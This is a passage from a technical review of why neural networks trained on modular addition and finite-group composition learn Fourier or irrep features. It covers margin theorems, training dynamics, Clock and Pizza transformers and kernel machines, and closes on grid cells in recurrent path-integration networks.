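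The last step is to make the worst case as good as the average. With p = 5 and only frequency 1, the correct answer leads its two neighbours by 0.69 and the other two wrong answers by 1.81, for an average lead of 1.25. Frequency 2 reverses these leads. If a network splits its budget equally between the two frequencies, the correct answer leads all four wrong answers by exactly 1.25, so the network reaches the upper limit. Morwani and colleagues call such a network, together with the weighting of the input pairs used for the average, a "certificate pair".

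The certificate also implies that every other network with the largest margin must have an equally high average lead, which only single-frequency neurons can achieve. Its wrong answers must also all score below the correct answer by the same amount. That pattern of scores contains every frequency, and each neuron can contribute only its own, so the network must have neurons for all frequencies.

### A correct network without sparse frequencies

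An appendix to the same paper describes a network of this type that gets every pair right without sparse Fourier weights. It has two neurons for each pair (a, b), and every neuron has one non-zero weight in each of its three lists. The first neuron has u(a) = 1, v(b) = 1 and a weight of 1/4 to the correct answer. The second has u(a) = 1, v(b) = −1 and a weight of −1/4 to the same answer.

When the input is (a, b), the first neuron contributes (1 + 1)²/4 = 1 and the second contributes nothing. When only one number matches, the neurons contribute 1/4 and −1/4, which cancel. For p = 5 this takes 50 neurons, and each neuron's weights are spread evenly over all frequencies.

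This recipe works for any table of answers, including a random one, so it doesn't use the group structure. Training therefore selects single-frequency neurons that the task doesn't require, even in the architecture for which the margin theorem predicts them. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain this selection either, because the theorem still holds when the network has more neurons than it needs to fit the table.

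The table's disadvantage is its small margin. Rescaling each neuron's three non-zero weights to equal magnitude gives the best balance for this design, but the table's margin is then still only about half the maximum for p = 5 and about a sixth for p = 71.

Morwani and colleagues also trained networks with 500 neurons on all pairs for p = 71. With squared activations and an L₂,₃ penalty, the margin approached the predicted maximum, and nearly all the power of each neuron's input weights was in one frequency. With ReLU activations and ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency had about 90% of the power. In both networks, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

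The norm's unusual exponent matches how the network's scores grow with its weights. In a two-layer ReLU network, scores grow with the square of the weights, so the matching penalty is ordinary weight decay, which penalises squares. In a network with squared activations, ordinary weight decay would favour neurons with large weights, and putting the whole weight budget into a single neuron would give the highest average lead. One neuron cannot do the task, so the certificate argument fails with this penalty.

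The theorem also describes only the networks with the largest margin, and gradient descent might stop at one with a smaller margin. Morwani and colleagues prove that the largest-margin networks use every irrep for the permutations of up to five objects, but for some other groups with real irreps, these networks leave some irreps out.

### Learning one frequency at a time

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how two-layer networks learn when their initial weights are very small. The loss often stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly and then flattens again. The paper approximates this pattern with two alternating steps.

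1. Neurons with weights near zero, which they call dormant, hardly affect the output, so the network's error stays constant. Each dormant neuron separately changes the direction of its weights to match the remaining error better. The degree of match is the neuron's utility. Small weight vectors turn much faster than they grow, so a neuron can find a good direction before it becomes large.

2. Once a neuron has grown enough to affect the output, it becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new, smaller error, and the dormant neurons start to match that instead.

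For modular addition, they replace the one-hot vector with a template x, a list of p numbers. Shifting the template by a places encodes the number a, and the network has to output the template shifted by a + b places. At the start, a neuron's utility is again a sum over frequencies with a product of three amplitudes in each term, but each term now also contains the cube of the template's Fourier coefficient at that frequency. Frequencies that are stronger in the template therefore have a large advantage.

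In their example, p is 20 and the template is the sum of three waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The Fourier coefficients are 10, 5 and 2.5, which correspond to wave heights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A neuron's maximum utilities at these frequencies are in the ratio 64:8:1.

| Frequencies learned | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.56 |
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.31 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 |

A network with 18 neurons trained by gradient descent learned the frequencies in this order, and its progress closely followed the approximation. By the end of training, the neurons had formed groups, each with one frequency and different phases. The lower bound on the waiting time before each drop is inversely proportional to the cube of the next coefficient, so halving that coefficient makes the bound eight times as large, other things being equal.

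The rule is addition modulo 20, which has ten non-trivial frequencies. The network uses three because the template contains only three. With a one-hot encoding, all coefficients equal 1 and the theory predicts no order among the frequencies.

The theorem by Kunin and colleagues seems too strong where it states that utility has no local maxima except at the template's strongest frequency, so that almost every dormant neuron should end up there. In the example, if a neuron has settled on frequency 3, moving 1% of its squared length to frequency 1 lowers its utility by about 0.7%, while moving 10% raises it by about 11%. Because small changes lower utility, frequency 3 is also a local maximum, and a neuron that starts close enough will stay there. The predicted order can still hold, because neurons with frequency 1 grow faster, but the starting weights can matter even if the encoding clearly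 favours one frequency.

Kunin and colleagues' proof that the method matches gradient descent in the limit of vanishing initial weights covers only a simple type of linear network. For modular addition, they assume that a whole group of neurons with the same frequency becomes active at the same time.

### Other groups and longer sequences

Marchetti and colleagues, in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend this approach to sequences of k elements from any finite group. A two-layer network receives the encoded elements and has to output their product. The theory predicts that the next irrep it learns is the one with the highest value of

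‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C·n)^((k−1)/2).

Here n is the dimension of the irrep ρ, and C is 1 if ρ is equivalent to its complex conjugate and 2 otherwise. The template's Fourier coefficient x̂(ρ) is now an n × n matrix, and ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. For sums of two numbers, the numerator is the cube from the previous example.

With a one-hot encoding, ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is 1 for every irrep, so the order depends on the dimension. For products of two elements, a two-dimensional irrep has 0.71 times the value of a one-dimensional irrep with the same C. For products of ten elements, the factor is 0.04. The preference for low-dimensional irreps is therefore much stronger for longer sequences, which may be why earlier experiments with two elements had trouble detecting it.

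Longer sequences also require many more neurons in a two-layer network. The useful part of each neuron's output is a product of terms from all k inputs, but the activation function also produces unwanted terms that other neurons have to cancel. For a cyclic group of odd order p and the activation xᵏ, Marchetti and colleagues construct a network with (k + 1)·2^(k−1) neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Modulo 5, that makes 12 neurons for sums of two numbers and 11,264 for sums of ten, still far fewer than the entries of a full table. They prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in general, and 2,205 training runs were consistent with the predicted scaling.

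Depth removes this problem. A recurrent network can multiply the elements one after another, with a width that does not depend on k. A feedforward network can multiply neighbouring elements in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes three layers for eight elements. Marchetti and colleagues construct both networks but do not prove that training finds them.

Their constructions use waves, but for addition modulo 5 the 50-neuron table could replace them. When Marchetti and colleagues trained recurrent networks on products of two cyclic groups of equal order, the networks learned one irrep at a time, and their recurrent weights mostly connected neurons with the same irrep. Since a table was also possible, the preference for irreps must come from the learner or the encoding.

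### How a neuron settles on one irrep

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gives a proof that does not require neurons to become active one after another. The network has two layers, squared activations and one-hot inputs, and trains on every pair of group elements. Each neuron's three weight vectors start in random directions and keep a fixed length. The output scale is small enough to keep all scores close to zero, so the proof can replace the loss with a simpler approximation.

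Under this approximation, each neuron evolves independently and increases an energy. This energy has one term for each non-trivial irrep, built from the product of the neuron's three Fourier coefficients. By the theorem, every neuron converges to a single irrep and its mirror image with probability 1 over the random starting weights.

To prove this, the researchers classify every point where a neuron could stop changing. Some of the unwanted points attract a neuron only if its three weight vectors start with exactly equal amounts of every irrep, which has probability zero. The others are saddles, from which the energy can still increase in at least one direction. Gradient training can end at a saddle only from a set of starting weights that also has probability zero. This leaves the points with a single irrep.

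Under the theorem, the Fourier coefficients for irreps of dimension 2 or more also become rank-one matrices, in which every row is a multiple of the same row, so the neuron uses only a small part of the irrep. Experiments on a non-commutative group with 21 elements showed both the single irrep and the rank-one structure.

The approximation limits what this proves about the original loss, because the paper shows that the two versions of training stay close over any fixed period if the output scale is small enough, but convergence concerns the limit of infinite time. Under other conditions, gradient training need not end in a wave. Memana's single neuron, for example, can memorise one cell of the addition table.

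For commutative groups, the researchers can also predict which irrep a neuron will learn. If no non-trivial irrep is its own mirror image, as in cyclic groups of odd order, all non-trivial irreps are equally likely. The reason is easiest to see when the phases are already aligned and the three weight vectors have equal amplitudes at each frequency. Each frequency's amplitude then grows at a rate proportional to its current size, minus a shrinkage rate that is the same for all frequencies and keeps the total length fixed. A frequency that starts with a slightly larger amplitude than another grows faster, so its lead keeps widening. The proof that the frequency with the largest initial amplitude wins covers only this aligned case.

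When the phases are not aligned, they also affect which frequency wins. He, Wang and colleagues (*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 2026) found that the winning frequency typically starts with both a large amplitude and phases close to their final relation. They compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights give each frequency in each neuron a ticket.

In the experiments on non-commutative groups, more neurons settled on higher-dimensional irreps. A random weight vector has more of its energy in these irreps, which gives them a head start, even though a neuron with a low-dimensional irrep can reach a higher final energy. This result concerns how many neurons end up with each irrep, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Marchetti and colleagues that low-dimensional irreps are learned first when training starts from vanishingly small weights.

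### What the group provides and what the learner chooses

The average margin, the utility and the energy all have a separate term for each irrep. Terms that mix different irreps vanish because the correct answer is the group product and the training data include every pair equally often. They would generally not vanish for an arbitrary table of answers. The group therefore determines a set of irreps, any of which a neuron can use without interference from the others.

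Each neuron uses only one irrep because of how the learner trades off weight size against output, not because the group requires it. A neuron's useful output depends on a product of three weights, while the length of its weight vector depends on a sum of squares, so concentrating on one irrep gives more output for the same length. This argument also addresses a case the invariance theorem had to exclude, solutions in which neurons trade places. The 50-neuron table is such a solution, and its low margin is a reason for training to avoid it.

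Which irreps the network learns depends on further details of the data and the learner. An uneven encoding can make some frequencies much easier to learn than others, or leave some out. With a one-hot encoding and a prime p, all non-trivial frequencies are equivalent in the task, so the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron uses. Across many neurons, all frequencies appear about equally often. Maximising the margin leads to the same coverage because the network needs all frequencies to keep the scores of all wrong answers equally far below the correct answer's.

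### Beyond squared activations and complete data

The proofs mostly assume squared activations, but He and colleagues provide some evidence that the results are relevant to ReLU networks. They trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on all pairs for p = 23, then changed its activation function without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares or absolute values but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with a linear or cubic function. ReLU is half the sum of x and |x|, and the x terms cancel across neurons when the neurons' phases are evenly spread. The trained network therefore depends on the |x| term, which resembles squaring, but this does not prove that training with ReLU follows the same path as training with squared activations.

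The proofs also assume that the network is trained on every pair or, for the margin theorem, that it has the largest margin on every pair. When He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, it first memorised them with a mixture of frequencies in each neuron. Weight decay later removed the weaker frequencies, leaving pure waves, and accuracy on the held-out pairs rose. The convergence theorem replaces weight decay with weight vectors of fixed length.

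Small architectural differences can change the function a network computes with its waves. Morwani and colleagues give each input number its own weights, whereas He and colleagues use the same weights for both. With shared weights, all frequencies and evenly spread phases, the score for 3 + 4 modulo 5 is highest at the correct answer, 2, but has two peaks half as high at 1 and 3, the answers to 3 + 3 and 4 + 4. A network with separate weights and the largest margin has no such extra peaks.

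The biggest mismatch with practice is the number of frequencies. The margin theorem requires all of them, and the ReLU network of He and colleagues used all 11 for p = 23, but the transformers that researchers have reverse-engineered use only a handful. A handful can be enough for perfect accuracy because even one frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, though its lead is very small. For p = 113, one frequency gives a lead of 0.0015 over the nearest wrong answers, while dividing the same weight budget equally among all 56 gives a lead of 1.01.

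The theorems do not explain why transformers use only a few frequencies. A shortage of neurons is not an obvious reason, since He and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of neurons in their two-layer network, using all frequencies produced the largest lead. Ordinary weight decay does not seem sufficient either, because Morwani and colleagues trained ReLU networks with it, and those networks still used the frequencies almost evenly. Transformers also differ in their attention layers, their learned embeddings and, in grokking experiments, their training on only some of the pairs, any of which could matter.

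## Experiments that change the learner: modular addition and finite groups

The proofs about training cover networks simple enough to analyse. Experiments can go further by keeping the task the same and changing the learner. If harmonics still appear with a different architecture, a different training method or no neurons at all, the part that changed was not necessary for them. Most of these comparisons use modular addition, and a few use non-commutative groups.

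### A transformer that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. A transformer turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention heads then compute weighted averages of the embeddings, with weights that depend on the input. This transformer had one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, with strong weight decay.

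From the trained weights, the researchers worked out the algorithm:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 for a few frequencies k.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies.

This is the angle method, run at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 at once. A single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total across the two frequencies is far below the correct answer's.

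A formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the network's error much larger, while deleting everything else reduced the error by 70%. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method, each with its own set of three or four frequencies. This is expected for a prime modulus, because all non-trivial frequencies are then equivalent in the task.

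*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes similar Fourier-based algorithms in transformers whose weights can take only two or three values, so these algorithms don't require finely adjustable weights either.

### Memorisation first, waves later

The transformer's first solution was to memorise its training pairs, which it did for about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the Fourier circuit, but its error on held-out pairs stayed high. That error fell suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay removed the memorised part.

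Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden progress during training by deleting from the network's output the five frequencies it ends up using. A memorised table spreads over all frequencies, so this deletion hardly affects it. As the network came to rely on the Fourier circuit, the deletion made its answers increasingly worse, even on the training pairs.

Two solutions fitted the same training data, and the learner moved from one to the other. Weight decay seems to have driven the move, because the Fourier circuit needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks in these experiments never generalised in this way.

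Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, saw a similar failure in a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and squared activations. They trained it by plain gradient descent on 40% of the pairs for p = 61. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not reach 100% without regularisation, but it did with a weight decay of only 0.00001. But explicit regularisation may not always be necessary. Nanda and colleagues cite Vimal Thilak and colleagues' argument that instabilities in some optimisers can have a similar effect.

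A network that memorises 30% of the table has not solved modular addition, so these failures are not examples of solutions without harmonics. They do show a bias in the experimental design, because researchers usually analyse only networks with perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, which excludes learners that only store the table cells they were trained on. This filter may favour harmonics. Training on the complete table removes the filter, and the theorems on training dynamics show that single-frequency neurons can still appear.

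### Clock and Pizza

Step 2 of the transformer's algorithm requires products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). Attention can compute them because it multiplies embeddings by weights that depend on the input. In all four heads of Nanda and colleagues' network, those weights closely followed waves in a and b at a single frequency. Two heads multiplied embedding waves of the same frequency by these weights, which produced the required products. The other two mainly amplified the embeddings.

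Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested what happens without this source of multiplication. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and introduced an attention rate between 0 and 1. At 1 the network has ordinary attention. At 0 the attention weights are constant, so the heads can only add the embeddings together. The researchers concluded that the two extremes use different algorithms, which give candidate c these scores at each frequency:

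- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. The Pizza uses the midpoint between the points for a and b on the circle. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the points are at 216 and 288 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 252 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 504 degrees, which is also the sum of the two angles, so the answer is again 2. A network can double an angle without multiplying two inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

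The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. For 3 + 4 it is 0.81. For 0 + 2 the points are almost opposite each other and the distance is only 0.31, so the correct answer's lead shrinks accordingly. Frequency 2 has the reverse pattern, so each frequency gives a larger lead where the other gives a smaller one. Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect in a trained Pizza network. Its accuracy was 32.8% when they reduced its embeddings to one circle and 91.4% with three. A Clock network with three circles still got every answer right.

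In the constant-attention network with one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate increased, and wider networks switched at a higher attention rate. The task and the harmonics stayed the same, so the architecture must have determined which circuit used the harmonics.

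This comparison left out most of the successful networks because it included only those whose embeddings formed clean circles. Among transformers with perfect accuracy, 34% of those with one layer and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers had such embeddings. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves.

Those networks may still have harmonics. Zhong and colleagues required the first four principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, to be almost pure waves, but the components can mix two frequencies that are equally strong. Some of the embeddings also resembled Lissajous figures, the curves made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. The researchers left these networks for later study, so it is unclear how many use only a few frequencies.

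### A disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms. They compared four architectures at modulus 59: transformers with ordinary attention, transformers with constant attention, and simpler networks that either add the two embeddings or join them end to end. For both kinds of transformer, they included trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published.

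They grouped all first-layer neurons with the same frequency instead of looking at neurons individually. For each group, every one of the 3,481 pairs (a, b) is a point whose coordinates are the inputs to that group's neurons. In the two transformers and the network that adds its embeddings, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. In the network that concatenates its embeddings, four components explained about 25% each, and the points formed a torus.

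The phases of the neurons account for the difference. A neuron in such a group receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the input to the whole group of neurons depends only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. If the phases vary independently, the input depends on all four sines and cosines, which trace out a torus. Adding the coordinates in pairs flattens the torus into the disc.

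When a network adds its two embeddings, its neurons receive only the sum, so they must apply the same weights to both numbers, which makes their phases for the two numbers equal. Concatenating the embeddings gives each number its own weights. The task allows either shape, but adding the embeddings forces the disc once the neurons use single frequencies.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally, and that all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle in different stages. Their measurements support a weaker claim. Across hundreds of trained networks, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most, and compared the architectures with a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.03 between the two attention types, a very small but statistically significant difference, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of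 them and the concatenating network.

The difference between the attention types was much larger on one of Zhong and colleagues' original measures, how similarly the output responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The statistic was 0.78 between the attention types, and 1.24 and 1.35 between each of them and the concatenating network. Some first-layer neurons in the ordinary transformers also received a wave in a + b, so attention performed some of the multiplication that the Clock requires.

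Clock and Pizza networks seem less different than Zhong and colleagues thought, but not identical. All four architectures organise their neurons into single-frequency groups, but the frequencies differ. The four groups that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted had frequencies 27, 17, 21 and 22. The geometry within a group depends on how the architecture combines its inputs.

### The number of frequencies

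The networks with the largest margin use every frequency, whereas transformers use only a handful. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, narrowed down the reason by changing one part of the network at a time. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned about n/2 frequencies for modulus n, which is nearly all of them. Adding either a trainable embedding or more hidden layers reduced the number to a handful, so attention is not necessary for the reduction. The researchers say they do not know why the reduction happens.

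They do prove that a few frequencies give a reasonable lead, and that the number needed grows only logarithmically with n. For n = 113, their bound implies that four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than 10% of the correct answer's score. With one frequency, the lead is about 0.15%.

They interpret these networks as using an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the exact theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine the number modulo 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for instance, the number is 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, here a set of evenly spaced numbers (3, 10, 17 and so on for division by 7), and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

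A neuron can pick out a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, a cosine neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6. The prime modulus 67 has no such cosets, but the neuron's responses to 0, 6 and 12 are still close, at 1, 0.996 and 0.982. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that produce nearly equal responses an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows down the answer to approximate cosets, and the output layer combines the evidence from several frequencies.

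McCracken and colleagues tested the underlying description of the neurons by replacing their inputs with fitted waves, and in most settings the networks kept perfect accuracy. With modulus 66, all the architectures also preferred frequencies that have exact cosets. Unlike with a prime modulus, the group's own structure makes some frequencies different from others, because no relabelling that preserves addition can turn frequency 1 into frequency 11.

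However, the term "approximate coset" is very broad. When the numbers are arranged around a circle in the order that suits its frequency, any single-frequency wave is positive on one continuous stretch, and that stretch counts as an approximate coset. Finding approximate cosets therefore adds little once we know that the neurons are waves. The account is more useful for describing how a few imprecise frequencies can together identify one answer.

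### A learner without neurons

Mallinar and colleagues made the most drastic change to the learner by using a kernel machine. It predicts by measuring how similar a new input is to each training example and taking a weighted sum of the similarities. It finds the weights by solving a system of linear equations, so it uses no neurons, random starting weights or gradient descent.

An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity. Mallinar and colleagues used a version called a Recursive Feature Machine, which adjusts the measure. In one variant, the similarity of inputs x and x′ is (xᵀMx′)², where M is a matrix that starts as the identity. The method then repeats two steps:

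1. It solves for the weights that fit every training example exactly.
2. It calculates how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the input. If J is the matrix of these derivatives at one training example, the new M is the square root of the average of JJᵀ over all examples.

Directions in which the input strongly affects the predictions therefore count for more in the next round.

For addition modulo 61, the machine's training error was zero from the first round onward. Its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. This rise could not be predicted from the training error, but the matrix M had been changing steadily from the start.

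M has 122 rows and columns, one for each entry of the two one-hot vectors. The blocks that relate the first number to the second became circulant, meaning each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. For p = 5, the row r, s, t, u, v would be followed by v, r, s, t, u. In some cases the shift goes the other way. Circulant matrices are closely tied to harmonics because multiplying a wave by one can change its height and phase but not its frequency.

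The pattern followed the operation rather than the numerical order of the inputs. When the same method learned multiplication modulo 61, M had no visible stripes at first. The non-zero numbers modulo 61 form a cyclic group of order 60 under multiplication, and each is a power of 2. After the researchers sorted the rows and columns by exponent, the circulant pattern appeared. The learner and the one-hot encoding were the same in both cases, so the task must have determined which group the pattern matched.

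### Which biases the kernel method removes

In the first round, M is still the identity, so the machine uses an ordinary fixed kernel. It fits all the training pairs and fails on nearly all the others. With one-hot inputs, two pairs resemble each other only if they have the same number in the same position, as (3, 4) and (3, 1) do. Each answer occurs only once in each row and column of the addition table, so every training pair that resembles a held-out pair has a different answer, and the similarities favor wrong answers.

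A fixed kernel can generalise if the inputs already reflect the group's structure. Mallinar and colleagues filled the first column of a circulant matrix with random numbers between 0 and 1, used the matrix to transform the one-hot vectors, and trained an ordinary kernel machine on the result. This machine generalised better than the one that learned its own features. The transformation also helped neural networks. When trained on 17.5% of the pairs, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs within several hundred epochs, whereas networks with one-hot inputs had not done so after 3,000.

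A random circulant matrix generally contains every frequency, at random strengths. Generalisation therefore required an encoding that treats shifts consistently, but the encoding did not need to have few frequencies. The learned matrices also contained more than a few frequencies. A solution exists that uses only four directions in the input, the cosine and sine of one frequency for each number, but neither the kernel method nor the neural networks in these experiments found it. Something more specific than the need to generalise must therefore cause transformers to use few frequencies.

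The experiment rules out neurons, layers, gradient descent, random initial weights and weight decay as necessary causes. It also means that weight decay can't fully explain grokking, even if it is important in neural networks.

Some inductive bias remains. Solving the equations exactly selects the function with the smallest norm among those that the kernel allows and that fit the training data, which resembles a preference for small weights. The squared similarity also supplies products of the two inputs without further learning, although a Gaussian kernel also worked. Updating M strengthens whatever already influences the predictions, and all 61 answers share the same matrix. Mallinar and colleagues point out that infinitely many functions give the right answers on one-hot inputs. They conclude that kernel machines and neural networks are both biased towards circulant features, despite being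 very different algorithms.

They also prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices carries out modular subtraction by Fourier multiplication, which means transforming both inputs, multiplying the results frequency by frequency and transforming back. The theorem assumes that the machine trains on all pairs and has a separate, hand-picked matrix for each answer. Because the machine uses all frequencies, the theorem does not distinguish computing with waves from looking up answers in a table. For inputs x and y, the score for answer c is the sum of x(a)·y(b) over all pairs with a − b = c. With one-hot inputs, only one product is non-zero, so the calculation is the same as looking up a cell in a table.

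### Irreps or cosets in permutation groups

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the transformer's algorithm to any finite group. In their account, the network converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of an irrep, and its neurons multiply them to obtain ρ(ab). The score for answer c is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, as it is when c = ab. For a cyclic group, the trace equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock formula.

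Their main example was a one-hidden-layer ReLU network that learned to compose the 120 permutations of five objects. Two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. One was the sign irrep, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The other was the standard irrep, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. When the researchers kept only the part of the scores that these irreps explained, the error on held-out pairs fell by 70%.

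The network learned the sign irrep after about 250 epochs and the standard irrep after about 50,000. Networks that started from other random weights learned different irreps, and not always in the same order. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish weak universality, in which networks share a general method, from strong universality, in which they also share the details. They found evidence only for the weak form.

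Dashiell Stander and colleagues challenged even the general method in *Grokking group multiplication with cosets*. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits that use cosets instead. One coset consists of the 24 permutations that move object 1 to position 3. A network can compose permutations by combining facts about cosets. If b moves an object from position 1 to position 3, and a moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5, then b followed by a moves the object from 1 to 5. Enough such facts identify the whole permutation.

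Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). Simple algebra resolves some of the conflict. There are 25 statements of the form "this permutation moves object i to position j", each true for the permutations in one coset. As functions on the group, they span a 17-dimensional space, made up of the constant functions and the 16 matrix entries of the standard irrep. Dividing the permutations into even and odd, which are also cosets, adds the sign irrep. The two irreps in Chughtai and colleagues' network are therefore exactly the ones that would appear if it used these cosets.

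We therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts by Fourier analysis of the network's embeddings or scores. Both accounts can even involve the same multiplication. If we write each permutation as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, multiplying two such matrices amounts to checking every chain of moves like the one from 1 to 3 to 5.

Individual neurons provide a better test. A neuron that detects membership in one coset needs to take only two values across the 120 permutations, while an arbitrary mixture of the standard irrep's matrix entries usually takes many. If trained neurons take only two values, the irrep is present, but the learner has selected a particular kind of function within it.

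Cosets cannot replace irreps in every group. A cyclic group of prime order p has (p − 1)/2 non-trivial real irreps, but its only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so its only exact cosets are single elements and the whole group. McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets partly for this reason. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets, but their experiments cover only cyclic groups.

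## Experiments that change the training target: grid cells in recurrent networks

Researchers have little choice of output format when they train a network to add modulo p, but more when they train one to track position. The network can output two coordinates, a distance and an angle, or the activity of simulated place cells centred on many points of the floor. Each format specifies the animal's position, so researchers can change the format while keeping the task, path integration, the same.

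Most of these experiments use a recurrent network, which computes its hidden activity g at each time step from its previous activity and the animal's velocity v:

g(t + 1) = φ(W·g(t) + M·v(t) + b).

Training adjusts W, M and b. The activation function φ is often ReLU, which keeps activity non-negative, or tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The output is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the hidden units' activity. After training, researchers send the simulated animal all over the room and draw a rate map for each hidden unit, showing the unit's average activity at each place.

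### Coordinates as the target

In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks of 100 tanh units to output the x and y coordinates of a simulated animal from its speed and direction. The training objective penalised position errors, large input and output weights, and high activity. Every unit also received random noise. Some units developed several firing fields arranged on a lattice, while others fired in parallel bands, along one wall, or in irregular patches.

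The networks' lattices tended to be rectangular in square rooms and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal rooms. Path integration cannot explain this difference, because movements add up in the same way in every room. The training data are a more likely cause, since walls change where the animal goes and how it turns. Real grid cells usually form hexagonal lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggested that laboratory rats may have known rooms of other shapes, and proposed testing whether rats raised in a single square enclosure have square grids.

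The lattices in these networks also repeated only a few times across the room. With so few firing fields, it is hard to tell by eye whether a map shows a lattice or a handful of blobs.

### Grid scores and filtered noise

Researchers usually settle this with a grid score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, describe how to compute it:

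1. Shift the rate map by every distance in every direction, and correlate each shifted map with the original. The resulting picture, the spatial autocorrelogram, has a peak at its centre. For a hexagonal lattice, six evenly spaced peaks surround it.
2. Cut out a ring that contains the surrounding peaks but not the central one.
3. Rotate the ring by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and correlate each rotated ring with the original.
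4. Compare the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees, where a hexagon lands on itself, with those at 30, 90 and 150 degrees, where its peaks land in the gaps.

If the correlations are 0.8 in the first group and −0.4 in the second, the score is 1.2. A similar score based on 90-degree rotations detects square lattices.

A map can have a high grid score without being periodic. Shifting a map left compares the same pairs of places as shifting it right by the same distance, so every autocorrelogram is unchanged by a 180° rotation. Its peaks therefore come in opposite pairs, and any three pairs around the centre resemble a hexagon. Low-pass-filtered noise, a random map smoothed until only broad blobs remain, sometimes produces this arrangement by chance. A grid score is thus weak evidence of periodicity unless we know how often filtered noise reaches the same score.

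This control weakened an influential result from 2018. Andrea Banino and colleagues had trained a larger network on simulated place cells with Gaussian tuning, in which a cell's activity fades smoothly with distance from its preferred location. They reported that grid-like representations emerge in a generic network trained to path-integrate. The grid-like units were in a layer after the recurrent part of the network, where dropout switched off a random half of the units at each training step. Dorrell and Whittington note the concern, raised by Ben Sorscher and colleagues, that these units are about as grid-like as filtered noise.

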